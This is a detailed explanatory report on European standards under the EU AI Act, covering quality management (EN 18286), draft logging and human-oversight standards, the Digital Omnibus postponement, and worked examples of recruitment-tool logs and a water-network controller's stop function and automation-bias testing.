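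The legislators probably intended more than that. Recital 21 of the European Union's 2026 amending regulation mentions standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations", and the Commission would have had little reason to cite a quality management standard that gave no presumption about quality management. But a recital cannot extend an article, so a cautious provider would follow EN 18286 and also keep evidence that it complies with Article 17 itself. Providers have time to prepare this evidence, because none has to comply with that article before 2 December 2027.

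### Does it require any runtime control?

The standard also addresses human oversight and cybersecurity, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) said when the national bodies approved it in June, but only indirectly. Under clause 4.4 of the draft, a provider chooses how to meet each of the Act's essential requirements, and under clause 8.3 it must turn that choice into concrete requirements for the system. The firm that sells job-ranking software would have to decide how its product will keep the logs that Article 12 requires, write this into the design, and verify the result.

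The firm would still have to decide for itself what to record. It might log every ranking with the model version that produced it, or log only the time the software started. The second log would be almost useless to a rejected applicant's lawyer, but the draft has no clause on log contents that would let an assessor reject it, so the assessor would have to rely on Article 12 itself. The draft also leaves the firm to decide how quickly a stop function must work.

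Post-market monitoring comes closest to a runtime control, since it covers systems already in use. But under EN 18286 the organisation does the monitoring, for example by collecting complaints and reviewing performance data. The monitoring clause alone does not require any function inside the AI system to record, limit or stop anything.

EN 18286 changes little for runtime controls, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything". The standard makes a provider more likely to have thought about these controls and gives an auditor documents to check, but no cited standard yet specifies how any of them should work.

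### Why JTC 21 did not use ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, was already available to companies when JTC 21 was drafting EN 18286, and adopting it would have saved the committee a good deal of work. The Commission rejected it because it did not match the Act, and the mismatch is clearest in the definition of risk. ISO management standards define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which could include a delayed product launch or damage to the company's reputation, while the AI Act addresses harm to other people. A company could manage risk very well under the ISO definition while its software treated applicants unfairly.

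JTC 21 also gave "quality" a narrower meaning than usual. ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, takes account of what customers expect. In the draft of EN 18286, quality means fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Employers might like ranking software that quickly discards most job applications, but their satisfaction would not count as evidence of quality.

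The draft and ISO/IEC 42001 still have a lot in common. An annex to the draft matches most of its chapters with chapters of ISO/IEC 42001, and CEN-CENELEC copied word for word the clause on documenting failures to meet a requirement. The annex gives no counterpart for the clause on a regulatory compliance strategy, which is central to Article 17. A company with a 42001 certificate has therefore done part of the work, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity. A company also does not need two separate systems. The draft suggests that makers of medical devices, who commonly follow the quality standard ISO 13485, build the new requirements into their existing processes.

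JTC 21 wanted similar independence for other standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (September 2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop two key AI Act standards, including one on risk, jointly with ISO and IEC.

The resulting draft on risk management, prEN 18228, has an annex on fundamental rights. The draft's definition of verification, which the EN 18286 draft reproduces, suggests several ways to check whether a provider has controlled risks to those rights, including consulting the people affected, testing under real-world conditions and asking independent experts to review the system. Such checks would not belong in a standard about risks to the company. They are also harder to make "objectively verifiable", as the Commission's request requires, than a test of whether a machine guard is the right size.

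### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. By that date, JTC 21 had adopted one standard and the Commission had cited none. An EU regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned.

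Recital 40 attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance, and of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise the cost of compliance too much. This is a reasonable argument for delay, especially for small providers that cannot afford lawyers to interpret Articles 12 and 14. But the delay also disadvantages the people the Act is meant to protect. For example, an applicant whom an AI system rejects in early 2027 cannot rely on Article 12 to ensure that the software kept a log.

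Some systems may remain exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully places one unit of a system on the market before the relevant rules apply can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A provider of software without adequate logs therefore has a reason to release it early and then avoid redesigning it, although frequent updates would make that difficult for many AI products.

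The new dates are fixed, and late standards would not postpone them automatically. Recital 40 says only that the Commission should have supporting measures in place in due time. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, a standard must enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by the time the Annex III requirements apply. The shortcut could save time, since nearly five months passed between the end of the EN 18286 enquiry and the close of the formal vote, but it would leave comments from the enquiry unresolved.

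The Omnibus adds to Article 40(2) a requirement that the Commission request, "without undue delay", suitable documents from the standards bodies on joint compliance with the AI Act and product law. For an AI-controlled infusion pump, such a document might combine the Act's logging requirements with those for medical devices, so the manufacturer could test and document one logging function for both. The documents need not all be harmonised standards, and those that are not would give no presumption of conformity.

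According to recital 21, these joint documents should build on standards the Commission has already cited under each law. EN 18286 is currently the only standard cited under the AI Act. The standards bodies could start combining quality management procedures for the pump's manufacturer now, but they have no cited AI standard on logging or stop functions to combine with the medical rules.

The missing standards also affect who may assess a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Section 2. If the standard on human oversight alone were missing in August 2028, and the Commission had adopted no common specification in its place, the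 manufacturer would need an outside assessor.

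## What would the draft logging standard make a system record?

The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, would leave most providers to decide which events their system must record. They would have to base that choice on their risk analysis and make sure it serves the purposes set by the AI Act. The Act itself lists what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera that searches a crowd for wanted people.

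### The duties in the Act

The automatic logging that Article 12 requires must cover events relevant to three purposes, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after release, as Article 72 requires
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use, as Article 26(5) requires.

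A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a provider retrained its job-ranking software to predict which employees will resign, that would probably be a substantial modification.

Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, while Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep the logs. Under Article 19, a provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). The duty to keep the job-ranking software's logs will therefore usually fall on the provider if the software runs in the provider's cloud, and on the employer if it runs on the employer's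 own servers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Deployers also need logs to meet other duties. Under Article 26(5), an employer that has reason to think the software may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. The employer is unlikely to notice such a problem if the software records nothing about how it treats applications.

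Articles 19 and 26, like the article on quality management, are in Section 3, so a cited logging standard might give a presumption of conformity with Article 12 but not with them. A provider that followed the standard's retention rules might still have to show separately that it had kept its logs for long enough.

### What the draft requires

The public enquiry on the draft began on 28 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The Serbian standards body's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dates the next stage 27 July, so the enquiry vote is probably over. CEN's entry forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, three months after the Commission's request is due to expire.

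If the Commission then took as long as it did over EN 18286, it would cite the standard around the start of September 2027. Providers of recruitment software would have three months before the requirements apply to them. At the Commission's average pace in 2026, the citation would come in February 2028, two months after the requirements apply.

The draft is meant for every sector and defines its central term, "event", broadly as a "change of states of any type" or of circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If an application arrives and the software never scores it, the missing score is an event. The examples in clause 5.1 come mostly from equipment and computing, such as a temperature reading, a device switching off, or a change in processor load, prediction accuracy or security status. None is a decision about a person, although the definition could include one.

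Clause 5.2 repeats the purposes in Article 12 and requires the provider to decide what level of traceability its system needs. For Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An assessor could test this by trying to reconstruct a week of operation from the logs. But an approved product can still treat people unfairly, and the draft does not require the reconstruction to be sufficient for rejected applicants.

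The provider must also evaluate the hazardous situations it has identified, meaning circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a potential source of harm. If any of the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute it, which could be far longer than six months. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm whether or not the victim is aware of it, so discrimination by recruitment software would count even if the applicant never suspected it. It is less clear whether losing one chance at a job is irreversible. The free preview of the draft ends at this rule, and the other criteria are available only in the paid text.

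The definitions of harm and hazard come from prEN 18228, the draft on risk management, which went to enquiry in the same month, according to CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A provider that has analysed its risks in this way has a list of hazardous situations and can consider what the system would need to record for someone to notice each one. The logging draft has one clause on identifying the events to log and another on continually reassessing that choice. It also covers storage, retention, privacy and the protection of logs. A log is poor evidence if the provider can edit it without detection, but cryptographic methods can make such edits detectable.

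The draft sorts the events into five groups, according to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition:

- events that help people analyse hazardous situations relevant to a system "presenting a risk", a legal term for risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable
- other events that help people analyse hazardous situations
- signs of a possible substantial modification
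- events for monitoring after release
- events that help the deployer monitor operation.

The first three groups of requirements serve the first purpose in Article 12, and the last two serve one purpose each, so the draft closely follows the structure of the Act. Its practical value will depend on how precisely the requirements in each group specify what a provider must record.

### Remote biometric identification

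For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) requires the log to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The draft has a sub-clause on each, according to CEN's contents list. If the table in Annex ZA includes Article 12(3), a provider of a face-recognition system who follows the standard should not have to prove compliance with that paragraph separately.

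The draft distinguishes between searching a database for one suspect's photograph and comparing everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist. It defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. A search for one photograph might last seconds, but a watchlist camera could run from morning to night. Under this definition, the camera's log might show the whole day as a single use.

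The Act's rule on input data protects passers-by because it does not require the log to keep the faces of people who match nobody. If the camera wrongly matches a passer-by with a suspect, the log contains the image, so an investigator can compare the two faces. But if the camera fails to recognise the suspect, a log that meets only the legal minimum contains no image of the suspect, so nobody can discover the failure from it.

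### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

prEN 18229-1 relies on the international draft ISO/IEC 24970 for the technical side of logging. It lists that document as a normative reference, so some or all of the document's content becomes part of the European standard's requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), a newsletter article on the pair, describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one relates it to the law. This follows the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice. The international text had reached its final draft by June 2026.

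The draft that went to ballot in November 2025, sold by iTeh Standards, describes a typical log entry as containing a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that produced it, an event-type code, the data itself, and an indication of severity. The draft also lists triggers for logging. Some arise in operation, such as a software error or a user's request. Others come from human oversight or from automated monitoring, for instance when a program detects drift in the model's behaviour.

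An annex offers an information model, which describes what data each type of event has and how to structure it. The contents list of DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition, marks the annex as informative, so it isn't mandatory. Two providers could therefore both follow the standard and produce logs with different structures, which would be harder for an authority to compare. Each provider must still document the structure it uses.

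Some of the main text is also optional. Clause 6.2 recommends that entries have a timestamp but requires only that the timestamp be accurate enough for the type of event. The documentation duties are stricter. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which it logs, and must specify what happens if logging fails, for example because the memory is full.

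ISO/IEC 24970 could not replace the European standard by itself. Its clause on recording events covers risk and monitoring but does not mention substantial modifications, and it has no clause on biometric identification. It also allows people to write log entries by hand, whereas Article 12 requires automatic recording. The ISO draft defines "provider" differently too, including any organisation whose services use AI, so a recruitment agency that only uses ranking software would be an AI provider under the draft but a deployer under the Act.

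Providers could not follow the European draft logging standard in full until the other standards it depends on were available, which could delay its use. It refers normatively to ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and the unfinished prEN 18228. The catalogue forecasts the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 for 14 June 2027, two weeks after the logging standard itself.

### An example: screening 2,000 job applications a day

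An employer's recruitment tool that ranks 2,000 applications a day might record six events for each one. Neither draft prescribes this selection, but it fits the advice in the appliedAI Institute's engineering guide *Record-keeping*, which recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and users' changes.

| Event | What the tool records | What someone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Application arrives | Reference number and file type | Applications that never receive a score |
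| Tool extracts facts from the CV | Which facts it found and which are missing | Documents that it misreads |
| Tool checks the input | Whether it supports the language and format | Use outside the intended purpose |
| Model scores the application | Model version, score and rank | A change in scores after an update |
| Recruiter opens the application | Staff code and time | Rejections by recruiters who never looked |
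| Recruiter decides | The decision, and whether it follows the ranking | Recruiters who always, or never, follow the tool |

A record of the fourth event could have these fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2028-03-14T10:42:07Z |
| Source | ranking-service-02 |
| Event code | score-produced |
| Severity | normal |
| Application reference | A-58213 |
| Model version | 4.2.1 |
| Input fingerprint | A short code computed from the extracted facts, which reveals if anyone later changes them |
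| Output | Score 41 out of 100, rank 1,312 of 2,000 |

The first four fields are typical parts of an entry in the ISO draft, and the rest are the data itself. The record omits the applicant's name and CV, which the employer's recruitment system holds under the same reference number.

The tool would write 12,000 records a day. At 1 kilobyte each, that is 12 megabytes a day, or about 2.2 gigabytes over six months. This fits easily on a phone, so storage costs would be a poor reason to record less. According to the ISO draft, logging also adds complexity and can slow a system down. These effects matter for a machine that reads its sensors thousands of times a second, but much less for a tool that receives an application every 43 seconds on average.

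Suppose version 4.2.1 misreads two-column CVs and finds no work experience in them. On the day of the update, the share of applications with no recorded experience jumps from 3% to 20%, and those applications get lower scores. The log shows the missing experience, the low scores and the new version number, so the provider can trace the fault to the update, and the employer can find the affected applications by reference number and score them again. If the tool had recorded only the scores, the provider might have concluded that the employer was attracting weaker applicants.

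A different fault would leave the log looking normal. Suppose the model has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down degrees from certain foreign universities, which disadvantages applicants of some ethnic origins. The tool reads their CVs correctly, runs the approved version and gives every applicant a score within the usual range. The recruiters share the preference shown in those past decisions, so they seldom overrule the ranking. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare scores between ethnic groups, but the log does not record ethnicity.

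Adding ethnicity to every record would be hard to justify. The new Article 4a in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows providers and deployers to process such sensitive data to detect bias only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. A separate bias test on a protected set of data fits these conditions much better than a permanent field in the log. The log could still record the test's result, because detecting unwanted bias is one of the triggers in the ISO draft.

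### Can providers be trusted to choose the events?

A provider that overlooks a risk will probably also fail to log the events that would reveal it. If the recruitment tool's risk analysis never considered CV layouts, the provider might not think to log which facts the tool failed to extract. Providers also have a motive to log little, since authorities and claimants could use a detailed log against them.

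The two drafts partly limit this freedom. Because the provider must document and justify its criteria, an assessor can challenge a recruitment tool that logs every restart but no scores. The European draft also acknowledges that a provider may not have identified every risk before release, and continual reassessment lets the provider add events later. According to the introduction to the ISO draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. If that is right, a provider's willingness to revise its list matters more than the quality of the first version, and is harder to assess.

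A fixed list of events to record would be easier to check, but existing lists work because each covers a narrow use. The Act has one for remote biometric identification, and regulators use others for event recorders in vehicles. A list that had to suit both an infusion pump and a recruitment tool might contain little beyond starts, stops and errors. A list for AI agents would be even harder to write, because nobody can list all their possible actions in advance.

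The committee could combine the two approaches. The standard would require a short core of records, which might include the time, the software version, the output and any human decision, and the risk analysis would determine what else to record. This would also help to satisfy the Commission's demand for objectively verifiable criteria, because an assessor could check the core in an afternoon without first agreeing with the provider about the system's risks.

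### What happened, and why

The log records application A-58213's score of 41 but not the reasons for it, which are mostly what a rejected applicant wants to know.

The log can, however, help someone find out whether the name of the university affected the score. If the provider has kept version 4.2.1 of the model and the employer still has the application, they can run the application through the model again, changing only the name of the university, and see whether the score changes. The log identifies the right version, and the fingerprint confirms that they are starting from the same input. This works less well for models whose output varies from one run to the next. It also requires the provider to keep old versions of the model, which the duties to keep logs do not cover.

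The applicant may also struggle to see the log. Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not give them a right to see the records. They may have a better chance under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which gives people a right of access to their personal data.

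### Keeping logs and minimising data

The GDPR also limits what companies can record, because they must collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. The records in the example are personal data even without names, because the employer can match the reference numbers with applicants. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), a guide for the privacy association IAPP, links the tensions between the two laws to their different approaches, as the AI Act regulates product safety while the GDPR directly protects individual rights.

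The GDPR mostly takes precedence over the AI Act. Under Article 2(7), the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions, one of which is on bias detection. Articles 19 and 26(6) also make the six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to data protection law. That doesn't let a company delete its logs after a week for privacy reasons, because a legal duty to keep a record is normally a good reason to keep it. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, describes the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules.

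In some cases another rule overrides the minimum. When police use face recognition on recorded footage to find a suspect, Article 26(10) generally requires authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, which the police may request up to 48 hours after the search. If authorisation is refused, they must stop that use and delete the personal data linked to it. This seems to include the matched images in the log, even if the system recorded them the day before.

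How long to keep logs beyond six months is harder to settle, because the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and the draft standard's rule on irreversible harm could require several years. Deciding what to log is similarly hard. The employer in the example will receive about 366,000 applications in six months. If each CV is half a megabyte, copying them all into the log would take only 183 gigabytes, so storage costs would not stop the employer from collecting too much.

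Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping names and CVs out of the log, as in the example. The ISO draft also provides for de-identification, which removes the link between a record and a person. But if the employer had removed the link before anyone discovered the fault with two-column CVs, it could have counted the affected applicants but not contacted them. The employer could instead keep the link for as long as applicants are likely to complain, then destroy it and keep the anonymous records to study long-term trends.

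The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, have been preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that they could adopt the final version by the end of the year. Without such guidance, an employer that wants to keep identifiable screening logs for two years, in case discrimination comes to light late, has to justify that period on its own.

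## Can a standard ensure that a person can stop an AI system?

A standard can require an AI system to have a stop function, and an assessor can check that it works, but no standard can guarantee that the person in charge will notice a fault in time to use it. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, covers reaction time for this reason. In some systems, harm develops faster than anyone can respond, so only an automatic stop will help.

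### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the system, where technically feasible, and others that the provider specifies for the deployer to carry out (full text in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*).

An AI system that controls the pumps and valves of a city's water network to keep the pressure within safe limits would probably be high-risk, as a safety component of critical infrastructure. A fixed upper limit on pump speed would be a built-in measure, while a rule that two operators must always be on duty would be a measure for the deployer, here the water company.

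Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

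The article sets no time limit for the halt and does not define a safe state. If the water controller took a minute to respond to its stop button, an assessor could object only that such oversight was not "effective". A standard could give the assessor a maximum response time to check against, or at least a method for calculating one.

Some of the conditions for a successful stop are outside the provider's control. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, explains that Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is easy to neglect, but a night-shift operator who has to phone a manager before pressing the stop button may lose more time on the call than any engineer could save by improving the software.

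### What the draft covers

According to ETUC, the working group settled the last comments in January 2026 on the old joint draft, which also covered logging and transparency, and then sent the draft to the Commission for review. A separate Part 3 existed by 11 March, but the Serbian standards body's entry, ISS (2026), shows that it also covered transparency at that point.

According to CEN, the German edition of the draft came out on 7 August, with comments due by 7 October. For the logging standard, CEN forecasts about a year between the start of the enquiry and publication. On the same schedule, the human oversight standard would appear in August 2027. If the Commission then took three months, as it did with EN 18286, it would cite the standard in early November, less than four weeks before the requirements apply to the water controller.

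The draft contains both requirements and guidance. It is mainly for providers and, like the logging draft, CEN does not limit it to any sector. The contents list from CEN shows which subjects it covers, though not how demanding each clause is. It divides oversight measures into three categories:

- Retrospective review takes place after the event. An engineer at the water company might go through the past week's pressure changes every Monday.
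- Alert-triggered intervention leaves people free to do other work until the system calls them, for example when the pressure rises unusually fast.
- Continuous monitoring means that someone watches the system while it runs.

The clause on the "reaction timeframe" comes before the one on selecting measures, which suggests that a provider should first work out how soon someone would have to act. A Monday review can find a setting that slowly wears out the pumps, but it cannot prevent a burst pipe on a Thursday. Continuous monitoring is not always the safest choice either, because few people can watch a normal-looking screen for eight hours without losing focus.

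The draft also has clauses on overload, on conflict, and on reviewing who oversees the system. The water company could realistically face overload, because one large fault can set off dozens of alarms in a few seconds and the operator has to find the one that matters.

Article 14 lets providers leave some measures to deployers, which tempts providers to leave them the difficult ones. The draft sets conditions for doing this and has a clause on "limitations on residual risk". That clause could be one of the most important in the document if it caps the risk that a provider may leave for the deployer's staff to manage. With such a cap, the provider of the water controller could not omit an automatic pressure limit and tell the water company to watch the gauges instead.

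### Four ways to intervene

The draft has separate functional requirements for four kinds of intervention, called disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The first three terms come from Article 14(4)(d), and the last corresponds to the stop function in Article 14(4)(e). If the terms have their ordinary meanings, the interventions would work as follows in the water network.

| Function | What the operator does | What the AI system does next | Main limit |
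|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores a recommendation to raise pump 3 from 60% to 80% of full speed | Keeps running, with pump 3 still at 60% | Works only if the system waits for a person to act |
| Override | Sets pump 3 to 60% when the system has chosen 80% | Keeps running, but leaves pump 3 alone | The operator must know a better setting |
| Reverse | Reopens a valve that the system closed an hour ago | Keeps running, with the valve open again | Cannot undo damage from the past hour |
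| Safe state transition | Presses the stop button | Gives up control while the pumps move gradually to a fixed, moderate speed | The city may have low pressure until someone restores normal control |

The first three let the operator correct one decision while the system carries on with the rest, so they are less disruptive than a full stop and operators will probably use them far more often. But each can fail in a different way. If the controller recalculates every pump speed every five seconds, an override that lasts only until the next calculation is almost useless. Reversal works only if the system has logged the earlier setting.

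Safe state transition is the hardest to design. Cutting the power to the pumps would stop the AI system's actions at once, but a sudden stop can send a pressure surge through the pipes and burst them. A long stop could leave a hospital without water. The safe state is therefore reduced operation, with the pumps running at a moderate speed that does not depend on the AI system.

Even pumping at a moderate speed is safe only for some faults. If a water main has burst, pumping will keep flooding the street, and the operator needs to close off that section of the network. A provider may therefore have to define several safe states and a rule for choosing between them. Machinery and financial trading already have stop functions designed around their own safe states.

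### When a person is too slow

Suppose a fault in the water controller makes the pressure climb, and a pipe bursts 20 seconds after the fault begins. The times in this example are illustrative.

| Step | Time it takes | Time since the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor detects the fault | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| The operator notices the alert | 8 seconds | 11 seconds |
| The operator decides what to do | 10 seconds | 21 seconds |
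| The network moves to a safe state | 4 seconds | 25 seconds |

The network reaches a safe state five seconds too late, and the pipe bursts one second before the operator presses the button. An instant sensor would cut the total to 22 seconds and an instant transition would cut it to 21, so neither would be enough alone. With the equipment unchanged, the operator would have to notice the alert and decide within 13 seconds, but in this example needs 18.

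An automatic transition skips both human steps. The sensor detects the fault in 3 seconds and the network reaches a safe state 4 seconds later, which leaves 13 seconds to spare.

The operator could not use those 13 seconds to decide whether to cancel the stop, because the transition has to start by second 16 to finish in time and the operator is not ready to decide until second 21. A cancel button would make the system look as if a person controlled it, without giving that person time to decide.

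When the stop is automatic, people still have to decide beforehand how much pressure should trigger it, and afterwards work out what went wrong and when it is safe to restart. If false alarms trigger the stop every week, the water company will be tempted to raise the threshold or disconnect the function, so someone should review each activation.

The automatic stop should also be independent of the AI system it stops. If the controller has misread the pressure, a stop function that relies on the same reading will not trigger. A separate pressure switch, wired directly to the pumps, would avoid this. According to VDE, providers must in any case build in constraints the system cannot override.

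A person cannot always act in time, so the draft needs its clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". But a provider could abuse the clause by declaring human intervention infeasible to avoid paying for a well-designed control room. A documented time budget would let an assessor challenge that claim by asking where each figure came from. If the operator's 10 seconds of decision time were due to a confusing screen, the provider should fix the screen before concluding that people are too slow. Reaction times vary, so testing the figures properly requires statistics and more than a few trials.

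### Do overseers catch errors?

Even an overseer with plenty of time has to realise that the system is wrong. Article 14 addresses this only by requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find it surprising that a regulatory law names this bias at all, and even more surprising that it names no others, since overseers are probably subject to several.

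Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

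These radiologists had the skill to read the images, but wrong suggestions misled many of them. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that a qualified person at the end of the process is a weak safeguard when the system fails. It does not show how often patients would be harmed in practice, because a product that was wrong on 30% of images would be unlikely to reach a hospital.

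Laux and Ruschemeier cite a 2022 paper by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc that found no evidence of automation bias. In three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The participants in the last experiment were civil servants. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

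The two results are compatible because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust machines more than experts, while Dratsch's team tested whether people can resist a machine's bad advice. The second question matters more for a stop function because an operator who accepts a wrong pressure reading does not prevent the burst pipe, whether or not a colleague would have been just as convincing.

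Training is the usual remedy, and the draft has a clause on training material, but a little knowledge of AI may not help much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers did not assign people to training, so the study does not prove that a short course makes overseers worse, but it is a reason to measure what a course achieves instead of only recording attendance.

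### Who takes the blame?

If people often miss errors, a duty to oversee the system could harm the overseers. Ben Green's 2021 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies escape accountability when an algorithm causes harm. After a flood in the water network, the provider could point out that the operator had a stop button and did not press it.

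Official guidance can encourage this. A guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), at one point places final responsibility on people at the provider and the deployer. But its passage on automation bias places final responsibility for a prediction or decision on the people who interact with the system, and adds that they must be properly trained.

One of the guide's examples shows why this may be unfair. A faulty device misreads a patient's blood, an AI system proposes the wrong dose of insulin, and the patient injects it without a doctor checking it. AESIA concludes that a doctor should have supervised the prescription. But if the false readings looked plausible, a doctor who checked the dose against them would have approved it. Taking a second measurement with another device would protect the patient better than requiring a doctor's approval.

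The best reply to Green is the draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias. If providers have to test whether people catch the system's errors, some of the responsibility returns to them. For example, a provider whose tests found that operators missed half of the dangerous settings could hardly blame an operator who later missed one.

The strength of this reply depends on details that the contents list does not give. A test protects operators only if a bad result has consequences, such as a redesign or an automatic limit. The clauses on awareness and testing together take up less than a page of the draft, since both start on page 21 and so does the next clause. That is enough space to require a test, but probably not to specify the number of participants, the share of errors and the passing score.

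### How to test the people as well as the button

Langer and colleagues describe methods for assessing human oversight that range from checklists to experiments. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that overseers have been trained and warned about over-reliance, and that a stop button exists. This takes little effort, but a control room could pass even if nobody there had ever caught an error. In an experiment, overseers watch the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the decisions that need correcting.

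Such experiments need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is unclear whether the provider should repeat the experiment after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment if the checklist is inconclusive. They also warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can usually justify its choice in hindsight.

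AESIA recommends a practical version of the experimental approach. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test whether staff notice them. For an insulin pump, the system might propose an inappropriate dose, which the doctor has to flag and correct. The mode works only in a test environment, because a planted error in real use could injure someone.

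For the water controller, a provider could show 20 operators 100 recommended pump settings each, 10 of them dangerous. If the operators accepted 60 of the 200 dangerous settings shown in total, the miss rate would be 30%. The provider should also ask a similar group to judge the same situations without recommendations. If that group made as many mistakes, the task itself would be too hard, and warnings about automation bias would not help.

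Operators probably do better in this kind of test than they would at work, because they know they are being tested and one recommendation in ten is wrong. In a real control room the system might be right for months, which gives people little reason to keep checking. A provider could make the test more realistic with fewer errors and longer sessions, but this would cost more because it would take many more hours to observe the same number of mistakes.

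Once the system is in use, logs can provide further evidence if they record both the proposed action and the final one, as AESIA recommends. If the water company's operators accept every recommendation for six months, a forced-error session could help show whether the system is performing very well or the operators are not checking it.

### Two reviewers for face recognition

Article 14(5) of the Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so the exception could cover many of the most sensitive uses.

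The draft makes the rule more like a runtime control. According to CEN's list, the draft covers the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which could mean the software withholds a match until both reviewers have confirmed it. An assessor could test this in minutes by trying to obtain a match with only one confirmation.

The draft also covers the reviewers' competence and how to keep them independent. Independence matters because a second reviewer who can see that the first approved a match may just agree. The software can hide the first answer until the second reviewer has decided, but it cannot make either reviewer look carefully at the faces. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did look at the images, and a wrong suggestion still misled most of them.

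### International and Spanish guidance

ISO and IEC are writing a separate document, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). A 12-week ballot on the draft began on 24 November 2025, and Portail Qualité still listed the document as under development in July 2026. The draft covers human control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle. It is for every kind of organisation, whereas the European draft is mainly for providers.

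ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance, as its title indicates. A company could learn a good deal by following it, but guidance is a poor basis for a presumption of conformity.

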